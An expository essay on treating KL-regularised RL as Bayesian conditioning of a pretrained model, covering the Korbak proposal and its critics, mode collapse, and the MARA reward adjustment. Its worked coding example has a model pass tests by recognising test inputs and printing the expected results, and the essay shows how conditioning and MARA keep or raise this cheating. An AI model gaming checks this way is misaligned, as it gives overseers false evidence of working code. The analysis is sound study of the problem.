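# Why an ideal Bayesian posterior over a pretrained model may still be the wrong alignment target

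## What it means to condition a pretrained model on a reward

A language model is a program that assigns a probability to every possible continuation of a text and writes by drawing from those probabilities. Developers first pretrain the model on an enormous body of text, so that its continuations resemble those in the text. They then train it further to shift the probabilities towards answers that people want, which may differ a good deal from answers that people have written. Much of the work known as AI alignment concerns this shift.

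One common way to adjust a pretrained model is reinforcement learning. The model produces answers, a scoring procedure gives each answer a number called the reward, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Developers usually add a penalty for drifting away from the starting model. With this penalty, the problem has an exact solution in the form of Bayes' rule, the rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence. The starting model serves as the prior belief and the reward serves as the evidence. A perfect training run would end at this revised model, and the question here is whether alignment should aim for it.

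### The reference model, the reward and the distance between models

Training measures how far a model has moved from the reference model, π0. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook-style account of deep learning theory, π0 is usually the pretrained model after further training on example answers. For a given prompt, π0(y) is the probability that the reference model produces the whole output y. The notation omits the prompt because the mathematics applies to each prompt separately.

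The reward r(y) can come from people. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) showed human labellers four continuations of a passage, asked them to pick the best, and fitted a reward model to predict their picks. For mathematics or code, a program can compute the reward by checking the answer or running tests. Fan (2026) points out in *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* that the training problem looks the same whichever source r comes from.

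Distance needs a definition too. The KL divergence of a model π from the reference model is

KL(π‖π0) = the average, over outputs y drawn from π, of log(π(y)/π0(y)).

With natural logarithms, the divergence is measured in nats. Suppose π produces only outputs from a set that has 10% of the probability under the reference model π0, and keeps their relative probabilities the same. Each of those outputs is now ten times as likely as before, so every log ratio equals log 10 and the divergence is about 2.3 nats. Similarly, a divergence of 10 nats corresponds to restricting π to a set with about 1/22,000 of the probability under π0. The order of the two models matters because the average is taken over the outputs of π. The divergence is large if π often produces outputs that π0 almost never produces, and infinite if π can produce an output to which π0 gives zero probability.

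Training then tries to maximise

J(π) = E[r(y)] − β·KL(π‖π0),

where E is again an average over outputs of π. The positive number β, the temperature, is the weight of the penalty: it sets how much expected reward a nat of departure has to bring in to be worth making. Ziegler and colleagues gave several reasons for having a penalty at all. It keeps the model's output varied, and it keeps the model near the kind of text on which the reward model learned its job. In their experiments on writing style it was also part of the task, since labellers judged only the style and the penalty had to keep the text coherent and on topic.

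### The exact solution in a few lines

Start by writing down a candidate:

π*(y) = π0(y)·exp(r(y)/β) / Z, where Z = Σ π0(y)·exp(r(y)/β).

The sum runs over all outputs, and Z is there only to make the probabilities add up to one. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

r(y) = β·log(π*(y)/π0(y)) + β·log Z.

Now put the right-hand side in place of r(y) in the objective. The penalty is an average of β·log(π(y)/π0(y)), so the π0 terms cancel and leave

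J(π) = −β·KL(π‖π*) + β·log Z.

The last term does not depend on π. A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical. So π* is the single best model. Every other model falls short of it by exactly β times its divergence from π*. *GIST* (2026), a paper on choosing training data, states this result for rewards of 0 and 1.

The argument needs Z to be finite. Dymetman (2026), in *Exponential families from a single KL identity*, notes that this always holds when the reward has an upper bound. Without one, Z can be infinite if very high rewards are not rare enough under the reference model. According to Dymetman, physicists know π* as a Boltzmann or Gibbs distribution, control theorists arrived at the same form in the 2000s, and language model researchers largely rediscovered it independently.

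### A coding task

For example, suppose a reference model attempts a programming task that has automatic tests. It solves the task honestly in 9% of attempts and fails in 90%. In the remaining 1%, it passes the tests through an exploit, such as recognising the test inputs and printing the expected results. Any pass earns a reward of 1, and a failure earns 0.

At β = 1, the formula multiplies the probability of each passing output by e, about 2.72, and that of each failing output by 1. It then divides every probability by Z, about 1.17, so that they sum to one. At β = 0.2, the multiplier for passing outputs is e⁵, about 148, and Z is about 15.7.

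| | Honest pass | Exploit | Failure | KL from the reference model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 9% | 1% | 90% | 0 nats |
| π* at β = 1 | 21% | 2% | 77% | 0.07 nats |
| π* at β = 0.2 | 85% | 9% | 6% | 1.96 nats |
| Limit as β goes to 0 | 90% | 10% | 0% | 2.30 nats |

Both kinds of pass earn the same reward, so conditioning multiplies their probabilities by the same factor, and the odds between them stay at nine to one in every row. Test results are a proxy reward here, the quantity that training actually raises. Only the honest solutions would earn the true reward, which is the quality the tests are meant to measure.

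### Where Bayes' rule comes in

Bayes' rule multiplies a prior probability by a likelihood (how probable the evidence would be if the hypothesis were true) and rescales the results to sum to one. The formula for π* has the same form, with π0(y) as the prior and exp(r(y)/β) in place of the likelihood, so π* can be called a posterior.

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) proposed reading the training problem this way in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, and they define the evidence in an appendix. They take a reward that is never positive and introduce a yes-or-no variable, "optimality", which is yes for output y with probability exp(r(y)). Conditioning the reference model on a yes by Bayes' rule gives π* at β = 1, and dividing the reward by β first gives π* at any other temperature.

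The coding task fits this scheme if we subtract 1 from every reward, which leaves π* unchanged because Z absorbs the constant. A passing program then has a reward of 0, so its probability of a yes is exp(0) = 1. A failing program has a reward of −1, so its probability of a yes is exp(−1/β), which falls from 37% at β = 1 to 0.7% at β = 0.2 as the temperature is lowered. At β = 1, this is like an inspector who approves every passing program and 37% of the failing ones. Someone who knew how often the reference model's programs fail, and heard only that the inspector had approved one, should think it 77% likely that the program fails, which matches the β = 1 row of the table.

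Conditioning a pretrained model on a reward r treats exp(r/β) as a likelihood. In one case the likelihood is genuine: Korbak and colleagues give the example of a reward that is itself the log probability that a text is non-offensive, and there the formula at β = 1 is plain Bayesian conditioning. For most other rewards the exponential is a stipulation, and someone has to choose β, which sets the strength of the "evidence". Fan therefore calls exp(r/β) a pseudo-likelihood and the result a generalised Bayes update. The mathematics is exact either way, but it is less clear how much weight to give the result because it is called a "posterior", since a Bayesian posterior is normally justified by a likelihood that describes how the evidence arose.

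### The filtered model

If the inspector never makes a mistake, conditioning becomes filtering. The filtered model is the reference model conditioned on a yes-or-no event, such as passing the tests. Failing outputs get probability zero, and each passing output gets π0(y) divided by the overall pass rate, so the passing outputs keep their relative probabilities. We can sample from the filtered model without any training by drawing from the reference model until an output passes, which takes ten draws on average in the coding task.

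*Whatever Remains Must Be True* (Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues, 2025) proposes the filtered model as the ideal target for problems with a reliable checker. Among distributions that always answer correctly, it is the closest to the reference model in KL divergence. The paper also proves that, for rewards of 0 and 1, π* converges to the filtered model as β goes to 0. This limit is the last row of the table.

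Some developers set β to exactly zero, which removes the penalty. Every model that always passes then earns the maximum reward of 1, so a model that prints the same exploit every time does as well as the filtered model. Even a small positive β would break this tie in the filtered model's favour.

### A penalty or a budget

Developers can cap the model's divergence from π0 instead of penalising it. With a KL budget, they seek the highest expected reward among all models whose divergence from π0 is at most some fixed number of nats. Ziegler and colleagues used both methods. They fixed β for summarising articles, and adjusted it during training to hold the divergence at 6 or 10 nats for continuing stories in a given style.

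The two forms have the same solutions. Yang, Salamatian and colleagues (2024), in *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment*, prove that the best model within a cap is unique and is π* at whichever β makes the divergence equal to the cap. If another model within the cap earned more expected reward than that π*, its penalty would be no larger, so it would score higher on the objective J. That is impossible because π* maximizes J. In the coding task, a cap of 1.96 nats therefore corresponds to the row for β = 0.2.

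This works only if the cap binds, a condition that *Universal Bounds for Self-Normalized Kullback-Leibler Estimation* (2026) states in its proof. In the coding task, the filtered model already passes every time with a KL divergence of 2.30 nats from the pretrained model. If the cap is 3 nats, many other models also always pass, and all of them are equally good solutions to the capped problem. The posterior must also exist, which is not guaranteed when the reward is unbounded above.

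Yang and colleagues show that if a model stays within the KL cap and its expected reward is within ε of the best possible, its divergence from the posterior π* is at most ε/β. At β = 0.2, a coding model that stays within the cap and has a pass rate within one percentage point of the best is within 0.05 nats of the posterior. The bound holds regardless of how the model was produced. Yang and colleagues apply it to best-of-N sampling, which involves no training and instead draws N answers from the reference model and keeps the one with the highest reward. Under strong simplifying assumptions (tokens drawn independently, rewards that add up token by token), they show that for long outputs best-of-N gets nearly the same expected reward as π* and so must be close to it. Any method that trades reward against KL divergence about as well as possible therefore has approximately the same faults as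 the posterior.

### Reaching the posterior and wanting it

Whether training reaches the posterior depends on optimisation. Nobody can list every possible response from a large model and compute π* directly, so algorithms such as PPO (proximal policy optimisation) sample responses, score them and adjust the model a little at a time. Ziegler and colleagues compared the outcome with the exact solution for a small model, with 124 million parameters and a known sentiment score as its reward. They estimated the best achievable reward by drawing many continuations from the reference model and weighting each by exp(r/β). After training on 2 million continuations, their models were still well short of that estimate, but longer training closed most of the gap.

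Some gaps between the trained model and the posterior are harder to close. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) uses a toy set of 27 three-token sequences, in which a sequence passes if its first and last tokens match. The trained model could see only the previous token, so it could not represent the posterior, which spreads its probability over the nine passing sequences. At a temperature of β = 0.1, training put 97% of the probability on a single sequence. A more flexible model that could represent the posterior also collapsed at low temperatures, though starting it from a solution found at a moderate temperature helped considerably. The posterior keeps all nine passing sequences in their original proportions at every temperature, so the lost variety in this experiment came from the training rather than the target.

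Whether the posterior is a good target is a separate question from whether training reaches it, and would remain open even if training were perfect. Korbak and colleagues similarly distinguish defining a model's desired behaviour from approximating it. In the coding task at β = 0.2, the posterior passes by using the exploit 9% of the time. If a trained model used the exploit in 60% of its attempts, it would have missed the posterior, and better training might correct this. If its shares matched the table, with the exploit at 9%, training would have worked perfectly. Anyone who still objected to the 9% would have to object to the reference model, the reward, the temperature, or the rule that combines them. Everything from here on concerns such objections.

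## The 2022 proposal to treat the posterior as the goal, and the replies to it

Bayes' rule gives a formula for the optimum, and Korbak and colleagues argued that developers should treat that posterior as their goal and reinforcement learning as one of several ways to approximate it. Their argument starts with what goes wrong without a KL penalty.

### Collapse under a perfect reward

Without the penalty, training maximises the expected reward, which is an average of the rewards of individual outputs, weighted by their probabilities. This average can't exceed the highest individual reward, so if one output scores higher than all others, the model reaches the maximum only by producing that output every time. Korbak and colleagues call this distribution collapse. They report that it makes text less fluent, less varied and more repetitive, and cite cases from translation, story writing, dialogue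 and code.

Poor exploration during training or a faulty reward can worsen the collapse, but it can happen without either. Even a reward that captured human preferences perfectly would have a highest-scoring text, and Korbak and colleagues argue that nobody would want a language model that could write only that text.

In a version of the paper for an online forum, Korbak illustrated the collapse with an experiment by Khalifa and colleagues (2021). The reward was 1 if a text contained the word "Paris" and 0 otherwise. The trained model lost nearly all its variety and repeated "Paris" as many times as possible, even though infinitely many sentences mention Paris and a second mention added no reward.

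This example doesn't quite match the argument, because no single text scores best. A model that wrote ordinary, varied sentences with one mention of Paris in each would also earn the maximum reward. Plain reward maximisation therefore permits the collapse without requiring it. The training procedure led to the collapse here, probably because a model writing word by word can make a mention more certain by raising the chance of "Paris" at every step. When a single output does score best, collapse is the exact solution, and better training would make it more complete.

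The KL penalty helps in both situations. In the Paris task, it breaks the tie in favour of the filtered model. When there is a single best output, the posterior still gives the others some probability. This does not guarantee much variety, however. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning for Generative Modelling Is Designed to Mode Collapse* attributes mode collapse under common settings to the target itself.

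### Choosing a target and approximating it

Training with the penalty minimises the divergence from the posterior, so Korbak and colleagues split alignment into two tasks, which they call modelling and inference. Modelling means writing down the distribution the developer wants the model to have. The developer might exponentiate a reward, or forbid curse words and leave the relative probabilities of all other texts unchanged. Inference means producing outputs from that distribution, or a close approximation, by fine-tuning or by filtering samples.

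Because modelling and inference are separate problems, researchers can sample from the posterior by some slow method and check whether the outputs are good before training a model. Korbak, replying to a reader, judged modelling the more neglected problem, because researchers rarely write down the target distribution and analyse it, while inference is a generic research problem on which progress will come anyway.

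Korbak and colleagues then offer what they call a double dissociation: reinforcement learning degenerates without divergence minimisation, but divergence minimisation works well without reinforcement learning. Their example of the second is generative distributional control, a method from Khalifa and colleagues that minimises KL(π*‖π) instead of KL(π‖π*). It averages over outputs of the target rather than outputs of the model being trained, so it is not reinforcement learning, yet its results are comparable. They conclude that the usual recipe succeeds because it minimises the divergence, not because it maximises reward.

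The success of generative distributional control is better evidence about methods than about targets. Both divergences are zero exactly when the model equals its target, so this success shows that developers can approach this kind of target with another method, but it does not compare the posterior with a different kind of target.

Minimising a divergence also preserves variety only if the target is varied. Korbak and colleagues count ordinary supervised training as divergence minimisation, with a set of example texts as the target. *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse* compares models trained this way with models trained by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Its early experiments found more collapse in text-davinci-002, an OpenAI model that had supervised training on highly rated samples, than in the RLHF models. Some RLHF models gave more varied outputs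 than their pretrained versions. Evidently, training on a narrow set of examples can make a model's outputs less varied without any reward maximisation.

### What the proposal left open

Korbak and colleagues took the reward as given and listed the problems that remain. A reward model is always a proxy for what people want, and a language model trained against it can learn to exploit its mistakes. Most of the people who supply the judgements are hired workers from the United States or Southeast Asia, whose preferences may not match those of the general population. They also disagree with one another. In two well-known projects, pairs of annotators agreed 68% and 72% of the time. Annotators agreed with researchers 77% of the time in one project and 63% in another. This disagreement makes it hard to define a correct reward model.

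They also admit that the Bayesian view gives little guidance on settings such as the temperature, and that it had not yet explained why expected reward grows during training roughly in line with the square root of the KL divergence from the reference model, as Bai and colleagues (2022) observed.

The posterior produces this pattern in the simple case where rewards under the reference model are normally distributed with standard deviation σ. Multiplying the reference distribution by exp(r/β) and renormalizing raises the mean reward by σ²/β without changing the spread, and the resulting KL divergence from the reference model is σ²/(2β²) nats. The gain in reward is therefore σ·√(2·KL), so quadrupling the divergence doubles the gain. This would explain the observation if we also assume that models partway through training lie close to posteriors at successively lower temperatures.

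### The argument over closeness

A commenter on the forum version liked the split between modelling and inference but doubted that a spread-out distribution is usually the right target. The commenter argued that the best action is not random, and that a model should normally give whichever output looks best given what it knows. If variety matters, developers should build it into the reward, since there is no special reason to expect that staying close to web text will produce, for example, ten different answers from ten parallel runs. On this view, closeness is a shortcut that is useful until people can specify what they actually care about. In the meantime, the commenter thought, the KL penalty helps by keeping the model exploring and by slowing its changes enough for the reward model to keep up.

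Another commenter defended staying close to the pretrained distribution on two grounds. First, feedback may never be good enough for tasks as hard as telling the truth, in which case staying near existing data is an important protection against optimising a bad measure. Second, if the goal is a model that predicts the world well, the pretrained distribution is already an attempt at that goal, and feedback only has to pick out the relevant part of it.

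Korbak replied to the sceptic that web text may already be roughly in line with human preferences and need only a small adjustment. Learning that adjustment should be easier than learning good behaviour from scratch, because the reward model only has to work on texts that resemble web text. Korbak also argued that a Bayesian should keep some prior rather than trust a reward model blindly.

The thread did not settle the matter. A later participant objected that Korbak had shown why collapse onto a bad output is harmful, but not why collapse onto the best output would be. Korbak had already attributed the disagreement to different views of what a language model should be. If it is a decision-maker, and language was only a means of building it, closeness to the pretrained model may have only instrumental value. If it is a conversational source of knowledge and common sense, being grounded in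 human writing may be valuable in itself.

### When a random answer is worth having

When only one answer is needed and the reward is trustworthy, the sceptic is right, because expected reward is a weighted average and no mixture of outputs can beat the best one. One participant's example was finding the shortest path through a maze, where spreading probability over the several shortest paths makes the answer worse. Many problems in mathematics and programming are similar.

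Always giving the most probable answer can be a poor strategy when someone draws several answers and needs only one to work. Suppose a bug has two candidate repairs, exactly one of which is correct, and the evidence gives repair A a 60% chance and repair B a 40% chance. A model that always proposes A succeeds 60% of the time, however many tries it gets. If the model instead picks between them at random with equal odds on each try, it has a 99.9% chance of proposing the correct repair at least once in ten tries.

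So randomness is useful here, but staying close to the pretrained model may not provide it. If the pretrained model favours A by 99 to 1, ten tries succeed only about 64% of the time, and a reward equal to each repair's chance of working would tilt the odds further towards A. For such cases, the sceptic proposed rewarding an answer for solving the problem given that the earlier ones had failed. A model with access to its earlier attempts would then propose A, and B if A failed, so it would always succeed within two tries without randomness.

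Korbak and colleagues partly anticipated this objection. They grant in a footnote that one might care only about the single best translation or summary, but they still see benefits in having the whole distribution. It shows how uncertain the model is, and the single most probable output is often poor. Sampling many solutions to a problem and taking the most common final answer can work better, as can picking the translation that agrees best with the other candidates.

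These are good reasons to have a distribution available before choosing an answer, but weaker reasons to give the user a random draw from it. The point about uncertainty also depends on the reward. Suppose the right confidence in "yes" for a yes-or-no question is 70%, the pretrained model gives exactly that, and a reward model scores "yes" 0.5 higher than "no". The posterior probability of "yes" is then 79% at β = 1 and 97% at β = 0.2. Neither figure measures how likely "yes" is to be true, unless the reward differences divided by β happen to reflect the real strength of some evidence.

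### Variety and closeness are separate benefits

Defenders of the penalty sometimes credit it with both variety and closeness. The two come apart if we expand the KL term:

−β·KL(π‖π0) = β·H(π) + β·E[log π0(y)].

H(π) is the entropy of the trained model, which measures how widely its probability is spread. The other term favours outputs with high probability under the reference model. A developer who cared only about variety could keep the entropy term and drop the reference model. The exact optimum would then be proportional to exp(r(y)/β), which is a posterior with a uniform prior over strings.

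That is a terrible prior for language. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models work with), there are about e^1082 possible texts of 100 tokens. If e^300 of these make sense, their reward has to be about 782β higher than that of gibberish for them to hold even half of the probability. With a pretrained model as the prior, gibberish is already rare, so a much smaller difference in reward is enough.

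Experiments also support this. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) reports that training with an entropy bonus and no reference model works poorly online, when the model learns from its own fresh outputs. SimPO, which also has no reference model, works well offline, when the model learns from a fixed set of comparisons. So the reference model may matter most when a model can earn high scores by producing unfamiliar text.

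This supports Korbak's point that the prior can do part of the reward model's work. It gives much weaker support to the idea that closeness to the prior is valuable in itself, since a reward that correctly penalized gibberish would not need the prior's help. The prior also contributes flaws as well as fluency. Korbak and colleagues open their paper by observing that pretrained models reproduce offensiveness, social bias and dishonesty from their training data.

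Using a single temperature weakens the appeal to Bayesian caution, because it discounts every score equally, whether the reward model was trained on thousands of similar texts or almost none. A careful Bayesian would discount the less certain scores more. The forum version suggests targets that do this by using the reward model's uncertainty, so that doubtful scores change the language model less.

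### Predicting the world

The argument about prediction is the defender's best reason to value closeness to the posterior in itself. A forecaster who always names the most likely weather is less useful than one who gives the chances of rain, sun and snow, and a forecaster who learns that it will be below freezing should revise those chances by Bayes' rule. Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues built on this idea in *Interactions with other approaches*. They want to use language models as predictors, and they define the "RLHF conditioning hypothesis" as the claim that RLHF produces a predictive model conditioned on something, as opposed to, say, an agent. They write that a KL penalty would be an effective way to make the hypothesis true if the result of Korbak and colleagues holds in practice.

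Some rewards translate easily into a condition. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of a reward of 1 if a camera image contains a cat and 0 otherwise. With a weak enough penalty, using this reward amounts to conditioning on there being a cat. A reward for how beautiful people find the image doesn't translate as clearly. Hubinger and colleagues recommend asking people how probable it is that an output has some property and using the logarithm of that probability as the reward, which makes the likelihood genuine. Failing that, they prefer a bounded reward, which limits how far the update can go. If rewards run from 0 to 1, the odds between two outputs can change by at most a factor of e^(1/β). Even then, many different conditions can fit the same reward equally well.

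Hubinger and colleagues suggest that some collapse might even be desirable for safety, because a model meant to predict humans should not often produce text that no human would write. They don't defend variety for its own sake. Pretrained models spread their probability too widely, because pretraining penalizes a model much more for giving low probability to things people write than for giving some probability to things nobody would write.

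*Aligning language models with human preferences* (Korbak, 2024) also keeps the view of alignment as conditioning, but ties it less closely to RLHF. The thesis treats RLHF as a special case of matching a target distribution, and reports that human preferences tend to have more effect when developers use them from the start of pretraining than when they use them only in later fine-tuning.

### Models that act

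One commenter asked whether the argument still applies to a model that queries a search engine or talks to a person during training. The environment then supplies part of the text, so the model has to do more than produce the right distribution of outputs. Korbak replied that one can treat such a model as a collection of distributions, one for each situation. Maximising reward would collapse each distribution onto a single best action, which is arguably what one wants from a decision-maker.

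Two things that are the same when the output alone determines the reward can also differ when an agent acts in an uncertain world. For example, with β = 1, an agent might have two options that the reference model chooses equally often. The safe option always earns a reward of 1. The gamble earns 10 with a probability of 1% and otherwise nothing, for an average of 0.1.

The policy that maximizes reward minus a KL penalty weights each option by the exponential of its average reward, and so gambles 29% of the time. Conditioning on success by Bayes' rule weights each option by the average of the exponential of its reward, which the rare jackpot dominates, and the resulting policy gambles 99% of the time. Someone who heard only that the agent had done extremely well would be right to infer that it had probably gambled, but that inference is awful advice on what to do next. In another discussion,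 Korbak called this an optimism bias, in which the agent in effect assumes that the environment will always deliver the best next state.

For agents, then, the Bayesian reading describes the usual training objective only if the exponent contains the reward averaged over what the environment might do. With that change, the agent no longer acts as if it will get lucky, but it still takes the worse option 29% of the time because the reference model took it half of the time. There is no reason to want this unless the reference model's choices reflected information about the gamble that the reward leaves out.

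### Doing without the penalty

The researcher Jacob Hilton, whom the sceptic credited with the point, doubted that the choice of objective mattered much in practice at the time. He reasoned that developers were changing their models only a little, so any method that raised the reward while limiting the change could work. PPO already limits how much the model changes at each update, and with suitable tuning developers could remove the KL penalty from the reward. Korbak agreed this was plausible, but regarded such limits as implicit KL penalties that still amount to updating a prior.

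The resemblance is looser than that reply suggests. PPO limits how far the model moves from its own recent version, and many small steps can add up to a large change. If training went on long enough, the limit on each step would not stop the model from reaching the collapsed optimum. The model stays near its starting point because somebody stops the run. Hubinger and colleagues also doubt that the formal convergence to the posterior holds when the regularisation is only implicit, though they suspect that the practical difference is small.

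Developers have since tried dropping the KL penalty on a large scale. According to Nathan Lambert's RLHF Book lecture *Regularization in RL, Why RL Generalizes, and Why SFT Forgets*, they often left it out when training reasoning models, which learn from programs that check their answers, so that the models could learn more. This counts against the claim that reinforcement learning degenerates without a KL term, at least as a prediction about training runs of ordinary length with rewards that are hard to exploit. Some regularisation returned as models began to use tools extensively, but it now aims to limit drift from the distribution that generated the training samples rather than from the pretrained model.

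## Answers with equal reward keep the odds the pretrained model gave them

The posterior multiplies each answer's old probability by exp(r/β) and divides by Z. Since Z is the same for every answer to a prompt, it cancels when we compare two answers, a and b:

π*(a)/π*(b) = [π0(a)/π0(b)]·exp((r(a) − r(b))/β).

The new odds are the old odds times a factor that depends only on the temperature and the difference in reward. Nobody can compute Z for a large model, but this ratio can be calculated from just two probabilities and two rewards, which makes the posterior easy to inspect. In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (2025), GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues used the ratio to work out whether perfect training would produce a varied model. They concluded that in common settings it would not. The paper appeared at the machine learning conference ICLR 2026 as *KL-Regularized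 Reinforcement Learning for Generative Modelling Is Designed to Mode Collapse*.

### Equal rewards and small gaps

If a and b earn the same reward, the exponential is exp(0) = 1, so the odds between them stay the same as in the pretrained model, whatever the temperature. Suppose a pretrained model solves a problem by one method a thousand times as often as by another, and the checker accepts both. The posterior also uses the common method a thousand times as often. Lowering β moves probability from wrong answers to the two methods, but it doesn't change the ratio between them.

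This limits how much more likely a rare answer can become. With rewards of 0 and 1, an output's probability can grow by at most a factor of one over the pass rate, which is ten in the coding task. If the reference model writes some unusually clever program once in a million attempts, that program appears at most once in 100,000 samples from the posterior.

When two answers have different rewards, the posterior multiplies their odds by the exponential of the reward gap divided by β, so even a small gap can change the odds greatly. At β = 0.001, a temperature GX-Chen and colleagues describe as a common choice, a gap of 0.01 multiplies the odds by e¹⁰, or about 22,000, and a gap of 0.1 multiplies them by more than 10⁴³. If the rewards come from a learned reward model, a gap of 0.01 could easily be noise, yet it would nearly determine which answer the posterior favors.

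A better answer that the reference model rarely gives can therefore overtake a worse one that it often gives. They draw level when

r(b) − r(a) = β·log(π0(a)/π0(b)).

GX-Chen and colleagues tested this on a toy problem with 100 possible outputs. Two of the good outputs had rewards of 0.75 and 1, and the lower-reward one was about 6.7 times as likely under the reference model. According to the formula, the two should be equally likely at β ≈ 0.13, and the trained model did switch to preferring the higher-reward output between β = 0.15 and β = 0.10. A developer could choose β to make two outputs equally likely, but matching a third good output to them would usually require a different β.

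Two answers with the same reward and some probability under the reference model also keep their old odds when the penalty is KL(π0‖π) instead of KL(π‖π0). The optimum then comes from a different family of distributions, β·π0(y)/(Λ − r(y)), where the constant Λ makes the probabilities sum to one. Answers with equal reward have the same denominator, so the ratio of their probabilities is the same as under π0.

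*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) argues that KL regularisation prevents mode collapse, by proving that the optimum gives every output some probability if the reference model does. This is compatible with the argument above, because an answer with odds of 10⁴³ to one against it still has some probability, even though nobody will ever see it.

### How much variety the posterior really loses

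GX-Chen and colleagues count a model as diverse only if it gives high probability to all its high-reward answers. The posterior can fail this standard even with unlimited computing power, good data and perfect optimisation. They therefore think that solving the stated problem correctly can itself cause the loss of diversity after reinforcement learning.

The conclusion is strongest when rewards differ slightly and β is small. The posterior is then narrower than the reference model, since it drops good answers that the reference model would have given. When rewards are equal, "collapse" is misleading because the posterior is exactly as varied among the accepted answers as the reference model was. If the posterior rarely uses a correct method, that is because the reference model rarely used it.

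One of their own experiments shows the difference. They asked Qwen2.5-3B, a language model with about three billion parameters, to pick 1 or 2 uniformly at random, and rewarded both numbers equally if correctly formatted. With an ordinary KL penalty, all but one run across a range of temperatures and random seeds ended up giving only one of the two numbers. In most runs this was 1, which the starting model favoured.

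The ratio rule doesn't predict this. A posterior would have kept the starting model's odds of answering 1 rather than 2, so a run that only ever answers 1 has exaggerated the model's original preference, and a run that settles on 2 has reversed it. These runs are better evidence of training that misses its target. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (Sinha, Elango and Liu, 2026) explains how this can happen when training only maximises reward, because each step reinforces the likelier of two equally rewarded answers more strongly.

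### MARA: paying more for rare good answers

The condition for two answers to draw level also suggests a repair. GX-Chen and colleagues adjust the rewards so that every good answer meets it, and call the method Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation, or MARA. For each batch of sampled answers, the developer sets a threshold τ for what counts as good. For a checker, τ can be a fixed number; for a learned reward model, it can be a high percentile of the batch's rewards. The algorithm then finds the good answer to which the reference model gives the highest probability and uses it as the anchor, z. Answers below the threshold keep their reward. Every good answer y gets a new one:

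r̄(y) = r(z) + β·log(π0(z)/π0(y)).

The rarer y is under the reference model, the larger the bonus. If we put r̄ into the formula for the posterior, the unnormalised weight of y becomes

π0(y)·exp(r̄(y)/β) = π0(y)·exp(r(z)/β)·π0(z)/π0(y) = π0(z)·exp(r(z)/β).

The probability π0(y) cancels, so every good answer has the same weight as the anchor. Differences in reward above the threshold no longer matter either, which removes the sensitivity to tiny gaps.

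For example, we can split the honest solutions in the coding task into programs that use a loop (8% of attempts) and programs that use recursion (1%), and treat each approach as a single output. The exploit also accounts for 1% of attempts. At β = 0.2, the loop is the anchor and keeps its reward of 1. Recursion is an eighth as likely, so its reward rises to 1 + 0.2·log 8, or about 1.42. The exploit also passes the tests and is as likely as recursion, so it gets the same bonus.

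| | Loop | Recursion | Exploit | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 8% | 1% | 1% | 90% |
| Posterior at β = 0.2 | 75.4% | 9.4% | 9.4% | 5.7% |
| Posterior with MARA at β = 0.2 | 32.5% | 32.5% | 32.5% | 2.5% |

MARA has made the two honest methods equally likely, as intended. It has also more than tripled the cheating, because the threshold selects whatever the checker accepts, including cheating.

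Another problem is that a real model writes strings rather than methods. The exact target gives each accepted string the same probability, so a method that can be written in a thousand accepted ways gets a hundred times the probability of one that can be written in ten. Among programs that pass the tests, those padded with pointless comments vastly outnumber the clean ones, so they get most of the probability. MARA has removed the reference model's preference for sensible text among accepted strings, which brings back the problem with a uniform prior. In practice, training starts from the pretrained model and can only reward strings it samples, which is probably why padding did not become dominant in the experiments.

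Sinha and colleagues avoid part of this by working with outcomes instead of strings. They divide each outcome's reward by the share of the sampled batch that reached it. Without a KL penalty, the target distribution is proportional to reward, so outcomes with equal reward become equally likely. The method requires deciding when two outputs count as the same outcome, which is easier for molecules than for essays.

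In *SAGE*, Lee, Kang and Hwang (2026) call changing the reward a partial remedy and change the reference model instead. They multiply π0(y) by a guide function q(y), which multiplies the odds of answer a over an equally rewarded answer b by q(a)/q(b). Ideally, q would be large for correct answers that the model rarely finds, but nobody knows in advance which those are. They therefore compute q from signals such as how uncertain the model is about its next word. On mathematics benchmarks, they report that the model succeeds more often on a single attempt and is more likely to succeed at least once in 256 attempts. They keep the KL penalty because, they say, dropping it encourages reward hacking.

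GX-Chen and colleagues show that MARA gives the same training signal as replacing each good answer's reference probability with the anchor's. So it effectively loosens the KL penalty, but only for answers that have already scored well.

### MARA on language and chemical models

On the task of picking 1 or 2, many MARA runs learned to give each number about equally often while still using the right format.

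GX-Chen and colleagues then trained Qwen3-1.7B, a smaller chat model, on 10,000 English conversations with a learned reward model. To test it, they sampled ten answers to each prompt and scored them with a different reward model. They compared their method with RLOO, the same kind of algorithm without the change of reward.

| | Score from the other reward model | Distinct answers in ten |
|---|---|---|
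| Starting model | 1.17 | 4.01 |
| RLOO | 1.28 | 3.88 |
| MARA, usual KL penalty | 1.45 | 4.14 |
| MARA, reversed KL penalty | 1.60 | 4.62 |

The number of distinct answers has a standard error of about 0.25, so with the usual penalty, MARA's gain in variety over RLOO is only about one standard error. The reversed penalty did better, but its optimum isn't the posterior discussed here. A measure based on similarity of meaning showed no gain, with MARA at 0.186 or 0.193 and RLOO at 0.192. The quality scores are more encouraging, since MARA scored slightly lower than RLOO on the reward model used in training but higher on a reward model not used to train either.

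Variety is more obviously useful in drug discovery, where chemists want many candidate molecules in case most fail. The reference model is a pretrained chemical language model, which writes molecules as strings of symbols. It was chosen because most of its strings are chemically valid. The reward combined predicted binding to a protein, resemblance to known drugs and whether software could find a way to make the molecule. Each method could score 10,000 molecules. On one task, MARA found 6,834 distinct molecules with a reward of at least 0.80, while REINVENT, a leading method, found 6,569. At a threshold of 0.85, MARA found 1,796 and REINVENT found 1,614.

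These gains are modest and depend on the settings. In an appendix experiment with twice the weight on the reward, REINVENT found slightly more molecules than MARA at the stricter threshold, 1,552 against 1,530. MARA's molecules also weren't always more varied in structure. At the looser threshold and the original weight, they had 59 structurally separate groups, compared with 67 for REINVENT's.

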